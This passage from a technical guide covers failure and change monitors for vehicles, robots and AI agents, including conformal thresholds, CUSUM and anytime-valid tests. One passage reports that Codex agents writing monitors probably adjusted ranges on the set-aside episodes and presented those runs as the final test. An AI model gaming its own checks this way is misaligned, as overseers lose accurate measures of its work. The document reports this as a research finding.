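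Codex had added a competence trigger to its change triggers. The deadlines fired falsely on 9% of unchanged episodes, compared with 1% for all the other checks.

Codex couldn't set a deadline on success in AppWorld, so it had its programs get the same information in two ways and compare the answers. For example, a program would request a filtered list from the service, then filter the full list itself. Misses fell from 95% to 0%, with no alarms on unchanged days. The researchers had predicted that at least half of the failures would still be missed. The paragraph helped three open models little, and their AppWorld checks still missed 84%, 87% and 100% of failures.

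Asking for broad coverage caused too many false triggers. The researchers told the Codex agents that wrote the 40 Seaquest programs to write monitors that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number. These monitors missed no failures, but they fired on 99.8% of unchanged episodes. Monitors written from a plain request missed 25% of failures and fired on about 1% of unchanged episodes.

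The team then told the authors to keep only ranges that also held on set-aside episodes, and to finish only after at least four of those episodes raised no alarm. The rate was still 99.6%, even though every author's last test, typically on six episodes, had shown no alarms. A monitor that fires on nearly every episode would almost never pass six fresh ones in a row, so the authors had probably used those episodes to adjust the ranges. An engineer working on a parcel vehicle can make the same mistake by widening limits until yesterday's runs pass and then reporting those runs as the test.

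### Robots: what gets in the way, and what fails

On a robot, it is often possible to narrow a change trigger to changes that could affect the task. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *PATCH*, did this for two robot arms, one folding a towel and the other putting a cup on a rack. They sorted 400 short stretches of recordings into four classes:

- Nothing unusual happens.
- Clutter appears and stays, but outside the arm's path.
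- A hand or towel enters the working area briefly and leaves.
- An obstacle enters the arm's path and stays there.

Only an obstacle that stays in the path should set off the monitor. One rival monitor measured how far each camera image was from familiar images. It fired on 1% of the normal recordings, 78% of those with harmless clutter, 90% of those with a brief obstruction and 99% of those with a lasting one. PATCH fired on 5%, 4%, 7% and 97%, respectively. On normal recordings alone, the image monitor would have ranked first of the five monitors and PATCH fourth.

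PATCH uses the arm's planned movements to mark the part of the image the arm is about to cross. It predicts how that area should look, discounts differences that the arm's own motion explains, and fires if any remaining difference persists. Zhou and colleagues added these parts one at a time. A monitor that reacted to any local image change fired on 97% of brief obstructions. Restricting it to the arm's path reduced this to 91%, and predicting the normal motion reduced it to 31%. Discounting the arm's own motion and requiring the difference to last reduced it to 7%.

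PATCH is still not a full competence trigger, because the team labelled recordings by where an object was and how long it stayed, without measuring whether the arm would have failed. An obstacle that the arm could have pushed aside is labelled as something the trigger should fire on. Clutter outside the path is labelled harmless, even if it would have caused a vision error that made the arm drop the cup.

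Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EqC*, labelled whole runs by their final outcome instead. They argue that a robot may cope well with a scene it has never seen, and may fail in a familiar one because an object slips. Their robot chooses its next movements by starting from random values and improving them step by step according to a learned score. In demonstrations, the score rises at a predictable rate as the movements improve. The monitor fires when the rise departs from that pattern for several planning steps in a row. It doesn't use the final outcome while the robot is running, but the team used outcomes from a tenth of the simulated runs to set its threshold.

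On the other nine-tenths, it caught 77.9% of failed runs and fired on 8.5% of successful ones. An alternative based on the original policy's training error caught 61.3% and fired on 10.2%. The test included ordinary scenes and scenes with altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds and other conditions.

The 8.5% is therefore not a false-trigger rate on unchanged machines. Judging by the number of runs and the success rates in each setting, only about 22% of the successful runs took place in ordinary scenes. The rate on unchanged machines could be anywhere from zero, if none of the needless signals came from those runs, to about 38%, if all of them did. Anyone planning to leave such a monitor running needs the successful runs in ordinary scenes reported separately from the rest.

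Robots with little in common can share a monitor if each reports how much of its task it has done. Cline, Macaranas and Farzan (2026), in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, measured this progress from 0 at the start of the task to 1 at the end. For the parcel vehicle, it could be the distance covered divided by the length of the planned route. Their detector predicts the next value, then compares the squared prediction error with its expected size, much like $q$ with a single channel. A separate rule fires if progress almost stops for several readings in a row, even when the prediction error is small.

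The stalled-progress rule is a competence test, though someone has to tune it so that planned pauses don't set it off. The prediction-error test is a change test applied to progress data. In one simulation, the researchers made a robot's progress readings noisier, and the detector reported a fault 11 steps later. The robot lost its assignment, although noisy readings alone don't show that it had stopped doing useful work.

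Cline and colleagues also varied the size of the fault. The detector reported a fault in 6.67% of runs at the normal noise level and in 8% of runs with no added bias. These are presumably false triggers, since there was no fault to find at those settings, though the paper lists them as accuracy. The rates would fit 2 runs in 30 and 4 in 50. Small biases gave rates of 2% and 0%, below the rate with no bias, which suggests that the counts are too small to support much of a conclusion.

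When progress data stop arriving, the detector's uncertainty grows until the detector suspends new fault reports. This prevents a gap in the data from causing a false trigger, but detecting a robot that has failed and stopped sending data then requires a separate alarm for lost contact.

### Testing whether a change does harm

Since one failure proves little, a competence trigger has to accumulate outcomes without becoming more likely to fire falsely each time somebody looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) designed a test for this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They wrote about learned predictors, but the method needs only a loss for each attempt, such as 1 for a late parcel and 0 for one on time. It fires when

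$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon$$

where $L_t$ is a lower confidence bound on the average loss in service after $t$ outcomes, $U_0$ is an upper bound on the average loss before deployment, and $\varepsilon$ is the extra loss that the owner will tolerate. The lower bound holds at all times at once, so checking after every parcel doesn't raise the chance of a false trigger above the chosen limit. A change that leaves the loss within the tolerance shouldn't set it off, however strange the telemetry looks.

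A simpler test of the same family is easy to do by hand. Suppose the parcel vehicle's owner will accept up to 5% late parcels and wants to know if the rate reaches 20%. A running number starts at 1 and is multiplied by 4 for every late parcel (0.20 divided by 0.05) and by 0.84 for every parcel on time (0.80 divided by 0.95). The trigger fires if the number reaches 100. As long as each parcel has at most a 5% chance of being late, whatever happened to the earlier ones, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. Four late parcels in a row at the start are enough to set off the trigger. At a steady late rate of 20%, it takes roughly 35 parcels to fire.

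The test is slow to detect a new fault in a machine that has worked well for a long time. After 100 parcels with only two late, the number has dropped below a millionth, and a fault that makes 20% of parcels late would take about four times as long to detect as it would with the number at 1. Never letting the number fall below 1 fixes this and turns the test into a form of CUSUM, but it weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 100 parcels between false triggers.

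Outcomes reported late delay the test and can also bias it. If the scanner records punctual parcels at once, but staff record a missing parcel only after searching for it the next day, the latest records will contain too many successes. If customers with complaints report first, the latest records will contain too many failures, and the trigger may fire on a healthy vehicle. Processing parcels in the order they left avoids both problems. For detecting lateness, it is even better to log every departure and count a parcel as late as soon as its deadline passes, so that a vehicle stuck on a ramp produces failures instead of an empty log.

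If checking an outcome is expensive, the owner can check a random sample. An owner who checks 1 parcel in 10 needs 350 parcels to collect the 35 outcomes in the example.

When no outcomes arrive, the test needs a substitute for them. Amoukou and colleagues (2024) extended Podkopaev and Ramdas's method in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* by training a second model to estimate when the first is wrong. This still requires known outcomes from earlier runs, and it works only if the estimates stay informative after the change. In *Leveraging unlabeled data to predict out-of-distribution performance*, Garg and colleagues (2022) estimated accuracy from a model's confidence and showed that every such method depends on assumptions about the kind of change. More thorough testing before deployment doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation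 certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) constructed two models that give identical predictions until an input that had always been zero becomes active, and then one fails.

### Matching the trigger to the outcome

A change trigger and a judgement about competence can also work in sequence. Cao and colleagues gave Codex unlabelled Seaquest recordings and asked whether the game had changed and whether the program was failing. Codex reported a change in all 120 episodes with harmful changes, 91% of those with harmless changes and none of the 80 unchanged episodes. It judged the program to be failing in 94% of the episodes with harmful changes, 9% of those with harmless changes and none of the unchanged ones. An owner could therefore use a sensitive change trigger to start a review, and begin a repair only if the review finds a failure.

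The reviewer has to be good, though. Another language model, GLM-5.2, read daily summaries of the online service, and in 57% of deployments it reported a change before one had happened. Reviews also take time, which "Deciding when a trigger may start a repair" weighs against the value of an early repair.

| When the outcome is known | What should set off the trigger | What to record | Main weakness |
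|---|---|---|---|
| At once, as with a scanner at the dock | Success below the stated level over several attempts, or no success by a deadline | Every attempt, including those that never finish | It can't prevent the first failure, so a dangerous machine also needs a change trigger |
| Late, as with a customer's report the next day | A change that could affect the task calls for inspection; the outcomes later confirm or dismiss it | Telemetry now, and outcomes matched to the runs that produced them | Harmless changes cause needless inspections while the outcomes are missing |
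| Not visible, as with a report that nobody checks | Disagreement between independent ways of getting the same answer, or failures in a random sample checked by hand | A second source of the same information, and the results of the hand checks | An error that affects both sources goes unnoticed until a hand check finds it |

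## Setting the threshold

A false-trigger limit means little until it has a unit. Suppose the small vehicle works in runs of 600 seconds and logs one score a second. If each healthy second has a 0.1% chance of a false trigger, and the seconds are independent, the chance of at least one false trigger in a run is

$$1 - 0.999^{600} \approx 0.45$$

To keep the chance of a false trigger to 1% per run, the chance in each second must be about 0.0017%. If healthy scores follow a normal distribution, this requires a threshold 4.3 standard deviations either side of zero, compared with 3.3 for a limit of 0.1% per second.

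A threshold can easily end up limiting the false alarm rate at each moment rather than over a whole run. *Tri-Info* (2026) predicts failures in robots whose neural networks turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its threshold varies over the run and is set at each stage so that successful runs exceed it with a chosen probability. This limits false alarms at each stage, but a run has many stages, so the rate per run can be much higher.

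Correlation between seconds also changes the false trigger rate per run. If each score lasted ten seconds before a new one replaced it, a run would have 60 independent chances of a false trigger instead of 600, and the 45% would drop to about 6%, although each false trigger would last ten seconds. Correlation can't raise the rate at the 4.3 threshold above 1% per run, because the chance of at least one false trigger is never more than the sum of the chances for each second.

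That protection holds only if the per-second chance of a false trigger is correct. On the warm day described earlier, healthy scores centred on +1.5 instead of zero. This put the 4.3 threshold only 2.8 spreads above their centre, and about 78% of healthy runs would contain a false trigger.

### Ranking whole runs

A safer way to set the threshold is to count runs instead of seconds. The engineer takes $n$ calibration runs, finds the largest score in each (ignoring its sign), and sorts these maxima from smallest to largest. For a limit of $\alpha$ per run, the threshold is the maximum with rank

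$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. This is a form of *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that get their guarantees from ranks and not from an assumed distribution.

With 99 calibration runs and a limit of 5%, $k$ is 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest maximum. The maximum of a new healthy run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five. The chance of a false trigger is therefore 5%, however strongly the seconds within a run depend on each other.

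The rule also gives the minimum number of runs. With 19 runs, $k$ is 19, and a new run has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the highest maximum, which just meets a 5% limit. With 18 runs, that chance is 1 in 19, or 5.3%. The formula still gives $k = 19$, but there are only 18 values, so the threshold must be infinite. A 1% limit needs at least 99 runs.

A common shortcut is to use the ordinary 95% quantile of the maxima, without the $n+1$ correction. With 19 runs, software that interpolates puts this quantile just above the second-highest maximum, which raises the expected false-trigger rate from 5% to almost 10%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a robot failure detector, uses the uncorrected quantile, so it treats its limit as approximate.

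The argument about ranks assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of any result. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this assumption, but a new run in warmer water or with a worn bearing violates it. So does a new run of 1,800 seconds, because it has three times as many chances to produce a high score as each calibration run.

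Even with exchangeable runs, the 5% false-trigger rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. One set of 99 may contain unusually quiet runs, which makes the threshold too low for the vehicle's whole working life. If the maxima have no ties, the true rate lies between about 2% and 9% for nine out of ten calibration sets. With 19 runs, the true rate has a 14% chance of being above 10%.

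An owner who will use only one threshold may want more assurance than a low average false-trigger rate across possible thresholds. To be at least 90% sure that the chosen threshold's true rate is no more than 5%, the engineer would use the second-highest of the 99 maxima instead of the fifth-highest. This stricter standard needs at least 45 runs.

### Ranked thresholds on robots

Several robot failure detectors published since 2025 set their thresholds from whole successful runs. Some vary the threshold as the task proceeds, since gripping an object normally produces larger scores than reaching for it. *Foresight* (2026) measures how far each run's score rises above the average at each moment, divides that by the usual spread at that moment, and ranks the runs by their largest result. It calculates the average and spread from the same runs it ranks, so those runs appear to deviate slightly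 less than new ones. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using some calibration runs to calculate the average and the rest to set the width of the band around it.

In practice, the false-alarm rates of such detectors can fall far from the intended limit. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, monitored a two-armed robot that a technician steered remotely to plug in data-centre cables. They set a false-alarm limit of 15% using only seven calibration runs, and repeated the test over 32 random splits of their healthy runs. On average 87.9% of healthy runs passed, a false-alarm rate of about 12%, but the standard deviation between splits was 17 percentage points.

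The average false-trigger rate of 12% is close to the 1 in 8 expected when the threshold is the highest score from seven runs, but it is weak evidence that the limit holds. A ranked threshold should keep false triggers within the limit for any score, even a meaningless one. When the team put random numbers through the same procedure, however, only 55% of healthy runs passed, so the procedure probably departed from the ranking rule somewhere.

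Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They split simulated robot tasks into training and test sets in 14 ways, with 66 to 90 successful calibration runs per split. The ranked run maximum met its false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of the splits on familiar tasks, and in at most 21% on tasks new to the detector.

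The result on familiar tasks is compatible with the guarantee, which covers the average and allows the true rate to exceed the target for many individual calibration sets. In the example with 99 runs, the true rate stays at or below 5% for only about 56% of calibration sets. The result on new tasks is a real failure, caused by the loss of exchangeability. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) had suggested that thresholds transfer well to new tasks, because scores on successful runs looked similar on old and new ones. It used a different detector, but Podolinsky and colleagues' result is a good reason to measure the transfer instead of judging it from plots.

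Podolinsky and colleagues also tried a stricter calibration, which requires 90% confidence that a threshold meets both a false-alarm target and an early-detection target. If no threshold qualifies, the method returns none, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 trials, depending on the target. When it did return a threshold, that threshold met the false-alarm target in every trial on familiar tasks and in 40% to 86% of trials on new ones. The method needs recordings of failures as well as successes. The false-alarm targets ranged from 10% to 50%, which is far too high for a trigger that starts repairs.

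### Waiting for the signal to last

A single extreme reading is often a glitch, so many triggers require the score to stay high. If scores are independent from one second to the next, requiring three high scores in a row lowers the small vehicle's threshold from 4.3 to 2.23 with the same 1% limit on the chance of a false trigger per run. The lower threshold makes moderate faults easier to catch, but severe faults take slightly longer to detect because the trigger can't fire before the third reading.

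This trade-off depends heavily on the scores being independent. If each score again lasts ten seconds, any high score repeats often enough to trigger the rule, and a rule designed to fire in 1% of healthy runs fires in 79% of them. The engineer can correct this by ranking whole runs again. For each calibration run, the engineer takes the smallest score in every group of three consecutive seconds and records the largest of these values. The run would have set off the rule at any threshold below this value, so it replaces the run's maximum in the ranking.

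In *Postprocessing of Autoencoder Reconstruction Error for Detection and Diagnostics of Faults*, Moon, Kohrt and colleagues applied a persistence rule to seventeen ground vehicles with engine or transmission trouble. The rule fires if the reconstruction error stays high for a set time, such as an hour, or spikes repeatedly within a longer period, such as 50 hours of engine time. On a vehicle with a defective fuel injector, a rule without persistence fired almost as soon as the test period began, while the persistence rule fired only once the spikes became frequent.

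On another vehicle, which had a cooling fault, one high spike in the healthy period had pushed the ordinary threshold so high that the trigger missed the fault. The persistence rule ignored that spike, so the threshold could be lower and the trigger caught the fault. The team set each threshold to the lowest value at which the trigger never fired during that vehicle's healthy period. The lack of false triggers in those data therefore follows from how the team set the threshold and does not measure the false-trigger rate.

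A persistence rule can also determine when a signal ends. Zhou and colleagues' robot-arm monitor turns its signal on after a set number of consecutive suspicious frames and off only after a set number of clear ones. The second count determines when the arm may resume work, and it keeps the signal from switching on and off repeatedly when the score is near the threshold.

Another option is to require two signals to agree. Römer and colleagues raise an alarm only if, over a short window, the robot's camera images look unfamiliar and its planned actions are unusually uncertain. If each signal alone falsely triggers on at most 5% of runs, the combination does too, because it triggers only when both do. The owner can't multiply the two limits and claim 0.25%, because odd lighting may well raise both signals at once.

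### Adding up small deviations

Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a memory of small deviations that a persistence rule would discard. To watch for lost thrust on the small vehicle, let $x_t$ be the score with its sign reversed, so that going too slowly counts as positive. Each second, the trigger updates

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

from a start of zero, and it fires when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ is usually half the shift that the engineer wants to catch. With $k = 0.5$, scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.5 give sums of 0.7, 1.0 and 2.0. On a healthy vehicle the allowance outweighs the average score, and the sum keeps dropping back to zero. A second sum watches for the vehicle going too fast.

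Engineers usually describe a CUSUM by its mean time to false alarm. With independent, normal scores and the common textbook choice of $h = 5$ for both sums, that time is about 465 readings. A vehicle that logs once a second would therefore have a false trigger in most 600-second runs. Reducing the chance to 1% per run requires a mean time of about 60,000 seconds, or 17 hours, and an $h$ of about 9.8.

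Correlation harms this rule more than the others. A score of 1.5 that lasts ten seconds adds 10 to the sum, which is enough to set off the trigger, so nearly every healthy run would contain a false trigger. As before, the engineer can avoid the formula by ranking the sum's highest value in each calibration run.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The monitor keeps a separate sum of prediction errors for each of three channels, acts on the largest, and takes its threshold from the highest values in healthy runs. The paper's plotted examples use a 5% limit on false alarms, but in one comparison the monitor raised false alarms on 17% of 63 healthy runs. In another comparison the rate was 36%, even though the calibration runs used the same setting for randomness in the agent's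 output. The rate was 75% when the calibration runs came from one language model and the monitored agent used another. Changing a component in a vehicle can likewise violate exchangeability and invalidate the threshold, even if nothing is broken.

### Limits that hold for an unlimited run

All the rules so far can limit false triggers per run or per hour, but with a fixed threshold none of them limits the chance of *ever* triggering falsely. At a false-trigger rate of 1% per run, a healthy vehicle has a 63% chance of at least one false trigger in 100 independent runs, and over enough runs a false trigger is practically certain.

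An *anytime-valid* test does limit that chance. Its basis is a result that Jean Ville published in 1939. Take a number that starts at 1, never becomes negative, and is never expected to grow, whatever has happened so far. Ville's inequality states that

$$P(\text{the number ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha$$

The test for late parcels in the previous section, which fired at 100, relied on this inequality. For the small vehicle, the trigger can multiply its number each second by

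$$e^{\,x_t - 0.5}$$

If healthy scores are independent and normal, this factor averages exactly 1. The trigger keeps a second number for speeds that are too high and fires when the average of the two numbers reaches 100. The chance of a false trigger is then at most 1%, however long the machine runs.

The logarithm of the number changes by $x_t - 0.5$ each second, which is the CUSUM recursion without the floor at zero. As with the parcel test, a long healthy period makes the trigger slow to respond to a fault. After 600 healthy seconds the logarithm is near −300, so it has to rise by about 300 just to return to zero before the trigger can fire.

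Staggered starts shorten the delay. A new number starts each second, and the trigger acts on a weighted sum of them all, with a weight of $1/(s(s+1))$ for the one that starts at second $s$. The weights add up to 1, so the guarantee still holds. A number that starts just before the fault has almost no earlier decline to recover from. Its small weight adds some delay, but that delay grows only with the logarithm of the time the machine has been healthy.

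The table compares the rules on a thruster that weakens after 600 healthy seconds at $u = 0.6$. Losses of 7%, 13% and 27% shift the score by 1, 2 and 4 respectively. The calculations assume independent normal scores. The first three rules each have a 1% limit per run.

| Rule | Average delay at 7% loss | At 13% loss | At 27% loss | False triggers on a healthy machine with no end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
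| One score beyond 4.3 | 2,070 s | 93 s | 3 s | One in about 17 hours |
| Three in a row beyond 2.23 | 860 s | 23 s | 3 s | One in about 17 hours |
| CUSUM, threshold 9.8 | 20 s | 7 s | 3 s | One in about 17 hours |
| Anytime-valid, one start | 610 s | 200 s | 87 s | At most a 1% chance of any |
| Anytime-valid, staggered starts | 35–40 s | 12–13 s | 5–6 s | At most a 1% chance of any |

Staggered starts take 15 to 20 seconds longer than the CUSUM to detect a mild loss of thrust, but their limit on false triggers covers the vehicle's whole working life. Even after a month of healthy running, they would detect a 7% loss in about 70 seconds. The CUSUM's speed may justify one false trigger in 17 hours if a person checks each signal, but the slower test is easier to defend when one false trigger could ruin a good model.

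The anytime-valid guarantee fails, however, if healthy scores tend to raise the number. On the warm day, with scores centred on +1.5, this trigger would fire within about six seconds.

### Testing a range of models

No model is exactly right, so a test of one exact model will usually fire sooner or later on a healthy machine. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) tests a range of models instead, so its monitor should fire only if the machine's behaviour falls outside that range.

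They illustrate this with a simulated agent on a line of cells. According to the model, a move left or right succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%, and otherwise the agent slips one cell the other way. But in the simulation a wind blows to the right, so moves right succeed 95% of the time and moves left succeed 55% of the time.

The monitor works like a gambler who bets against the model. One possible bet multiplies the monitor's number by 1.1 when a move to the right succeeds and by 0.4 when it slips. This bet is fair, because even at the most generous probability the model allows, the average factor is

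$$0.85 \times 1.1 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.995$$

which is below 1. In the wind, the logarithm of the number grows by about 0.045 per step. With a 5% limit, the alarm level is 20, and an agent that always moves right reaches it after about $\ln(20)/0.045 \approx 67$ steps. In general, the delay is about $\ln(1/\alpha)$ divided by the growth per step. A greedier bet, which pays more for success but zero for a slip, has a higher average payoff in the wind, yet it loses everything at the first slip.

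Kurečka and colleagues prove that, for models of this kind, every monitor that stays within the limit has a betting counterpart that fires no later on any sequence of events. The proof does not identify the right bets, so a monitor has to learn them from what it observes. On a line of 13 cells with an agent that moves left 90% of the time, a monitor given the wind in advance would need about 130 steps on average. One that learned each cell and direction separately took about 2,100. One that used only the probability the model had assigned to each outcome took about 1,200, and one that also used the agent's position took about 350.

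A monitor can miss some mismatches because of what it records. Suppose the agent moves left and right equally often, and the model's middle estimate is that 25% of moves slip. In the wind, 5% of moves to the right and 45% of moves to the left slip, which still averages 25%. A monitor that tracks only predicted probabilities, and not direction, will show no error and never detect the wind, however long it runs.

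The small vehicle could have the same problem in a steady current. If its speeds are 0.03 too high heading east and 0.03 too low heading west, the average residual over a survey with equal time in each direction is zero. Recording the heading with each residual would reveal the current. Allowing a range of models also hides faults by design. If the model permits thrust to vary by 10%, a 7% loss does not count as a mismatch.

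In simulations, the false-alarm rate stayed below the 5% limit in all 148 test cases where the model or its range was correct. A reference monitor with access to the truth fired within 10,000 steps in 210,221 simulated runs, and the team's main monitor missed 5.0% of these. The team also adapted two earlier kinds of monitor to work with ranges. The one that scored predicted probabilities missed 15.8% of the same runs, and the one that learned each transition separately missed 21.5%. On the line and grid tasks, using the agent's position nearly doubled the number of runs that the main monitor detected.

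All these tests used simulated systems with a finite list of states and known probability ranges, which aren't available for a real vehicle. The monitor also responds to change, so it would fire on the wind even if the agent still reached its goal every time.

### Dividing one limit across a fleet

A fleet of machines with several channels each has many more opportunities for a false trigger than a single channel does. The probability of at least one false trigger is never more than the sum of the channels' separate probabilities, however the channels are correlated, so an owner can set a limit for the whole fleet and divide it among the channels. A channel whose faults are dangerous can have a larger share, which lowers its threshold and shortens its detection delay.

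Suppose an owner has 20 of the small four-channel vehicles, and each completes ten 600-second runs a day, 250 days a year, for a total of 50,000 runs a year across the fleet. The 1% limit per run, which seemed strict for one vehicle, would allow 500 false triggers a year, an average of two per working day.

If the owner will accept 12 false triggers a year, the limit is 0.024% per run and 0.006% per channel per run. If the scores are normally distributed, the threshold for a single reading rises from 4.3 to 5.3. That small increase is enough only if the normal distribution is accurate for events that occur once in ten million readings, which nobody can check with a few hundred runs.

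Ranking avoids that assumption but needs many more runs. A limit of 0.006% per channel requires at least 16,666 calibration runs. The engineer can reduce this number by scaling the channels to the same healthy spread, taking the largest score on any channel in each run, and ranking those largest scores. The whole 0.024% then applies to one number per run, and 4,166 runs are enough.

One vehicle would need 417 working days to make that many runs, but the whole fleet needs 21. Pooling the fleet's runs is valid if the vehicles are exchangeable. If they aren't, the limit may still hold for the fleet on average while one vehicle with a noisy thruster produces most of the false triggers. A month of runs also covers only one season, a problem discussed in "Running the test on unchanged machines".

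If the owner wants at most a 1% chance of any false trigger in the fleet, ever, each of the 80 channels can have at most a 0.0125% chance, and its anytime-valid test must reach 8,000 instead of 100 before it triggers. At a 7% loss of thrust, this adds only about nine seconds to the delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the alarm level. A ranked threshold could not meet this limit. Each new run would need its own share of the 1%, so the shares would have to keep shrinking, and a finite set of calibration runs can't support ever smaller shares.

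A rule based on single readings can limit the chance of a false trigger over unlimited time if its threshold keeps rising. For one vehicle with one channel, the rule could allow a chance of $1\%/(m(m+1))$ on the $m$-th run, since these chances add up to 1% over all runs. The threshold would be about 4.5 on the first run and 6.0 on the hundredth, again assuming scores are normal far into the tails.

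Dividing the limit controls how many false triggers the owner should expect, but not how they are spread over time. If warm water raises every vehicle's scores in the same week, all 12 false triggers allowed for the year may occur within two days, and an owner with one technician should plan for that.

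## Running the test on unchanged machines

A threshold with a 1% limit per run is a prediction about healthy runs that the engineer hasn't collected yet. It can be wrong because the calibration runs were too few or too alike, or because the machine's work has changed since. To find out, the engineer runs the finished trigger on unchanged machines and counts how often it fires. The work goes in this order:

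1. Write down what counts as unchanged.
2. List the normal variation that the runs must cover.
3. Assign separate runs to fitting, calibration and testing.
4. Freeze the trigger.
5. Switch repair off, so that signals only go into a log.
6. Run the machines.
7. Review every alarm under a rule fixed before the first run.

### What counts as unchanged

No machine is exactly the same on two different days, so the definition needs two lists. The first names what must stay fixed. For the small vehicle, that is the hull, the thruster, the speed sensor and the model. The second gives the range within which everything else may vary, as in this example:

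| Condition | Range that counts as unchanged | How to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 20% to 100% charged at the start | Start runs at all levels, not only after a full charge |
| Water temperature | 4 to 24 °C | Spread the runs over the seasons, and until then claim only the temperatures tested |
| Payload | Up to 5 kg, with no net in tow | Use the loads in last year's service log |
| Operator | Anyone trained to launch it | Include the newest operator as well as the engineer who built it |
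| Wear | At least 95% of a new thruster's push in a bench test | Include the most worn vehicle that still passes |
| Software version | The version named in the test plan | Start a new test after an update |

The definition, including its wear limit, has to come before the results. At $u = 0.6$, a thruster at 95% adds 0.285 instead of 0.30, which shifts the score by −0.75. The CUSUM from the previous section, with its allowance of 0.5, then gains about 0.25 a second and passes its threshold of 9.8 in roughly 40 seconds. Without a written limit, engineers could disagree about whether this is a false trigger or a correct detection of wear. Under the 95% rule it is a false trigger, so the CUSUM needs a larger allowance.

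Software can go in either list. An owner who updates the control program every two weeks and wants to keep the same trigger across updates should treat several versions as normal variation and test them all.

Six conditions at three levels each make 729 combinations, which is too many to run. If the result should describe ordinary service, the engineer can draw test conditions at random from the service log, so a condition present in 5% of service appears in about 5% of the runs. Rare extremes, such as a nearly flat battery in cold water, need extra runs that are reported separately, because including them would distort the overall rate. "Calculating the false-trigger rate and its uncertainty" covers how many runs the test needs.

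The logs should confirm that each condition really varied. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robot arms whose learned skills are updated over time. According to their stored records, the simulation shifted objects at random by up to 5 cm, but when they read the code, they found that it passed this setting between parts of the program and never applied it.

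### Too few runs, or runs too much alike

Cao and colleagues measured how the choice of normal runs affects their general monitor. In Seaquest, with 5 reference episodes, it raised false alarms on 9% of unchanged episodes and missed 9% of failures. With 10 reference episodes, these rates were 6% and 2%, and with 20 they were both 3%.

A range measured on a few runs is usually too narrow. If the runs are exchangeable and a statistic has no ties, a new run falls outside the range of $n$ earlier runs with probability $2/(n+1)$. That is 33% for 5 runs, 18% for 10 and about 10% for 20. Tracking many statistics would raise the monitor's false-trigger rate further, but the monitor keeps only the ranges that also hold on another set of normal episodes.

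The variety of the episodes mattered as well as their number. With ten Seaquest episodes chosen to be alike, the test gave false alarms on 10% of unchanged episodes, no better than with the five in the first comparison. With ten that spanned the range of normal outcomes, the rate was 6%. The difference was much larger in the simulated online service, where the rate was 18% with similar episodes and 1% with varied ones. Using varied episodes changed the share of missed failures by at most about two percentage points.

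The monitor's false-alarm rate in Craftax was 68%, although the researchers had predicted at most 5%. An earlier test on the same game had given 4%, but its episodes had a median length of 211 to 250 steps, and the monitor computes many of its statistics over windows of 500 steps. The later test used days of 6,000 steps, in which the world restarted whenever the character died. The study doesn't separate the possible causes, but longer days fill the monitor's windows and also give it more chances to fire. The short episodes didn't reveal the problem, so test runs should be as long as the runs in service.

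### Separating the runs and freezing the trigger

Fitting runs set the model's coefficients and the healthy spread, calibration runs set the threshold, and test runs are used only for measurement. Cao and colleagues kept this separation for their general monitor. It learned ranges from 20 episodes, discarded those that failed on ten others, and was then tested on unchanged episodes not used in either step.

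The engineer should put all of a day's runs into either calibration or the test, and do the same with each vehicle's runs if the fleet is large enough. On the warm day described earlier, every healthy score was 1.5 too high. If half of that day's runs went into calibration and half into the test, the threshold would already allow for the error, and the test couldn't show how the trigger would behave on the next unusual day. Test days should also come after calibration days, because the trigger will be used on future runs.

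Along with the threshold, the engineer freezes the model, the spread, the treatment of missing readings, the number of consecutive high scores required, and what happens to a running sum after a restart. If a trigger compares each reading with a moving average, the engineer freezes the average's starting value and update rule but lets the average itself move as it would in service.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any edit to the file changes the hash, so comparing hashes shows whether a frozen file was altered. Cao and colleagues wrote their predictions in dated files before doing the work the predictions covered, and their job logs recorded the hashes of those files and of the analysis code. They published all 120 predictions, including the 36 that failed.

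Another way to enforce the freeze is to hand the trigger to an outside evaluator. *Second International Diagnostic Competition (DXC’10)*, by Kurtoglu, Narasimhan and colleagues (2010), describes a competition that used ADAPT, a power system of batteries, relays and electrical loads in a NASA laboratory. The rules required entrants to submit their final programs by 16 August, for NASA to evaluate on 15 September.

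If the engineer changes the trigger after seeing the test results, the old test runs become calibration runs, and the new version needs fresh test runs. Cao and colleagues ran the first two trials of their monitor on altered versions of Seaquest. They revised the monitor after each of these trials and tested every revision on alterations they had not used before.

### Switching repair off

During the test, signals are logged but repair is turned off, because a refit would mean that later runs no longer measured the original trigger on an unchanged system. For example, a false trigger on a choppy afternoon could cause the control program to refit the drag coefficient from 0.25 to 0.27. On the next calm day, with the vehicle cruising at 1.20, the model would predict 1.176 and healthy scores would centre on +1.2. With the 4.3 threshold and independent scores, more than 40% of such runs would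 contain a false trigger, instead of 1%. A different refit might make the trigger fire too rarely.

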